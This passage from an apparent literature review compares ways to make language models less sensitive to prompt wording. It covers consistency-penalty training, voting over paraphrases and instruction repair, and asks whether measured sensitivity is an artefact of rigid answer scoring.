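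On validation data from the training tasks, both Llama models' predictions were most similar across templates when the models were trained with the penalty. This advantage disappeared on the unseen tasks, where the smaller Llama model's predictions differed more across templates with the penalty than with any other method that trained on many templates. In accuracy, too, the penalty mostly matched or trailed simple training on varied templates. Such training had already cut the divergence between templates two- to fivefold compared with using one template per dataset, so there was little left for the penalty to remove.

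Putting only one template in each batch helped most reliably in the smaller models. For Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, where the score measures overlap with the expected text from 0 to 1. Putting all the wordings of an example into one batch narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates, but mainly by lowering the best score. The gradients from different templates had opposite signs on 57–64% of the weights.

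With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% of performance. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the penalty's weight only on their two smallest models, so a better setting might have helped the larger ones. Their result still makes the gains reported by Hejabi and colleagues less convincing, because that study compared transfer to other datasets with that of an untrained model, not with that of a model trained on varied templates with correct labels.

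### Voting over paraphrases

At inference, the user can have a model reword the question and answer each version, then take a vote. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) tested this on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks, which cover film reviews, mathematics, exam questions and questions about images. The main model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, wrote two, four or six paraphrases in a single call, then reasoned through each one before answering.

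They compared this with two other ways of getting several answers. One adds typing errors to the question. The other submits the same prompt repeatedly, which produces different answers because the model samples its words at random. A split means that the answers to a question were not unanimous, measured with four variants on the five benchmarks other than film reviews:

| Source of variation | Gain over one answer (points) | 95% confidence interval | Questions with a split |
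| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrases | +1.79 | 0.88 to 2.71 | 27.4% |
| Typing errors | +1.25 | 0.25 to 2.21 | 37.8% |
| Same prompt repeated | +0.92 | 0.04 to 1.79 | 22.8% |

Asking the question several times in the same words would have produced about half of the gain from paraphrases. Rewording adds the other 0.87 points, a difference that Kozodoi and colleagues found statistically significant.

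Typing errors produced the most disagreement but improved accuracy less than paraphrases did, because a split vote is less likely to produce the right answer when the questions are damaged. The difference in disagreement was largest in mathematics, where typing errors split the answers on 38.0% of questions and paraphrases on 8.3%. One wrong character in a formula can turn it into a different problem. On questions about images, changing both the wording and the image reduced accuracy to 65.1%, compared with 66.1% for a single answer and 68.1% for paraphrases alone.

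Paraphrases can alter a question too, sometimes helpfully. One economics exam question reads only "Tariffs and quotas", followed by four statements. The model wrongly chose the statement that they raise the quantity sold domestically, but chose correctly when a paraphrase asked how tariffs and quotas affect the quantity sold. Kozodoi and colleagues argue that the paraphrase added no information, but it did rule out the option about prices. The example is also less convincing because they report a three-to-two vote for the right answer, yet describe the model as answering correctly on only two of the five wordings.

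Voting costs two to six times as much as a single answer, and Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that a gain of one or two points may not justify that. Paraphrases still gained about 1.5 times as much accuracy per dollar as repeating the prompt. The benefit also shrinks as models improve. On a multilingual exam, voting over paraphrases raised Haiku from 79.75% to 82.50% and the larger Sonnet from 85.50% to 87.50%. Opus, the largest, went from 88.25% to 88.50%, or one more correct answer out of 400. Typing errors lowered its accuracy to 87.00%. Haiku with voting was still less accurate than a single answer from Sonnet, so someone who can afford the larger model has little reason to vote with the smaller one.

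### The closest thing to a direct comparison

No published study seems to compare a consistency penalty with voting over paraphrases on the same model and budget. Sadrieh and Štefánik mention a 2025 study by Seleznyov and colleagues that tests both kinds of method, but on small format changes such as different separators.

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, come closest. They searched for misspellings and word substitutions in an instruction that hurt accuracy most, then tested several remedies on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, using three text classification tasks. One remedy has the model write several corrected versions of the instruction and takes a vote over the resulting answers. Another trains the model to give the damaged instruction a similar internal representation to the original. These are the shares of accuracy lost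 to the damage:

| Method | Word substitutions | Misspellings | Average reduction in the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 17.4% | 7.7% | |
| Voting over corrected versions | 13.0% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Training on representations | 11.3% | 5.3% | 33.8% |
| One corrected version, no vote | 13.0% | 1.6% | 41.7% |

Voting and training performed similarly overall, with voting better on misspellings and training better on substituted words. Simply asking the model to repair the instruction beat both on average, and fine-tuning it for repair and repeating the process raised the reduction to 59.2%. This suggests that restoring the original is a better goal than agreement when text is damaged. The result may not apply to paraphrases, which have no damage to repair. The methods also had different budgets, and the training compared representations rather than outputs.

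By the earlier accounting, training the medical model on 500 pairs for three epochs takes about 9,000 forward passes. Voting over four paraphrases adds four calls per question, one for the rewording and three for the additional answers. On yes-or-no questions, where each answer takes about one pass, training would use less compute than voting after at most about 2,250 questions, not counting any tuning.

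### How much of the sensitivity is real

Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring rather than the model. Rewording the prompt can easily change the form of the reply, and a program that looks for the letter "B" will mark "the second option" as wrong even if B is the second option. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared rigid scoring with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

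On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with rigid scoring, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between templates in the rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the rigid scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of evaluation.

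Their own check by human annotators supports a narrower conclusion. The annotators marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. For the other 27%, correctness varied with the wording. That share was 14% for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, even though its average accuracy barely changed, so the number of answers that became right must have nearly matched the number that became wrong. Like a question-level flip rate, this share grows with the number of wordings and is much lower for a single pair. The annotators' agreement statistic implies that two random templates differ in correctness on at most about 9% of questions.

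The objection affects some of the training results more than the voting results. Kozodoi and colleagues reply that they extract answers in the same way for every method and measure disagreement between the model's own answers. Gupta and colleagues found that the first word of the output gave a different answer from the full written response on up to a fifth of prompts. Hejabi and colleagues score each option by its probability, a method that Hua and colleagues criticise. Part of the jump on HellaSwag could therefore come from training the model to assign probabilities in the form that the scoring requires. Using a judge to score written answers from both the original and the trained model would show how much of the gain remains.
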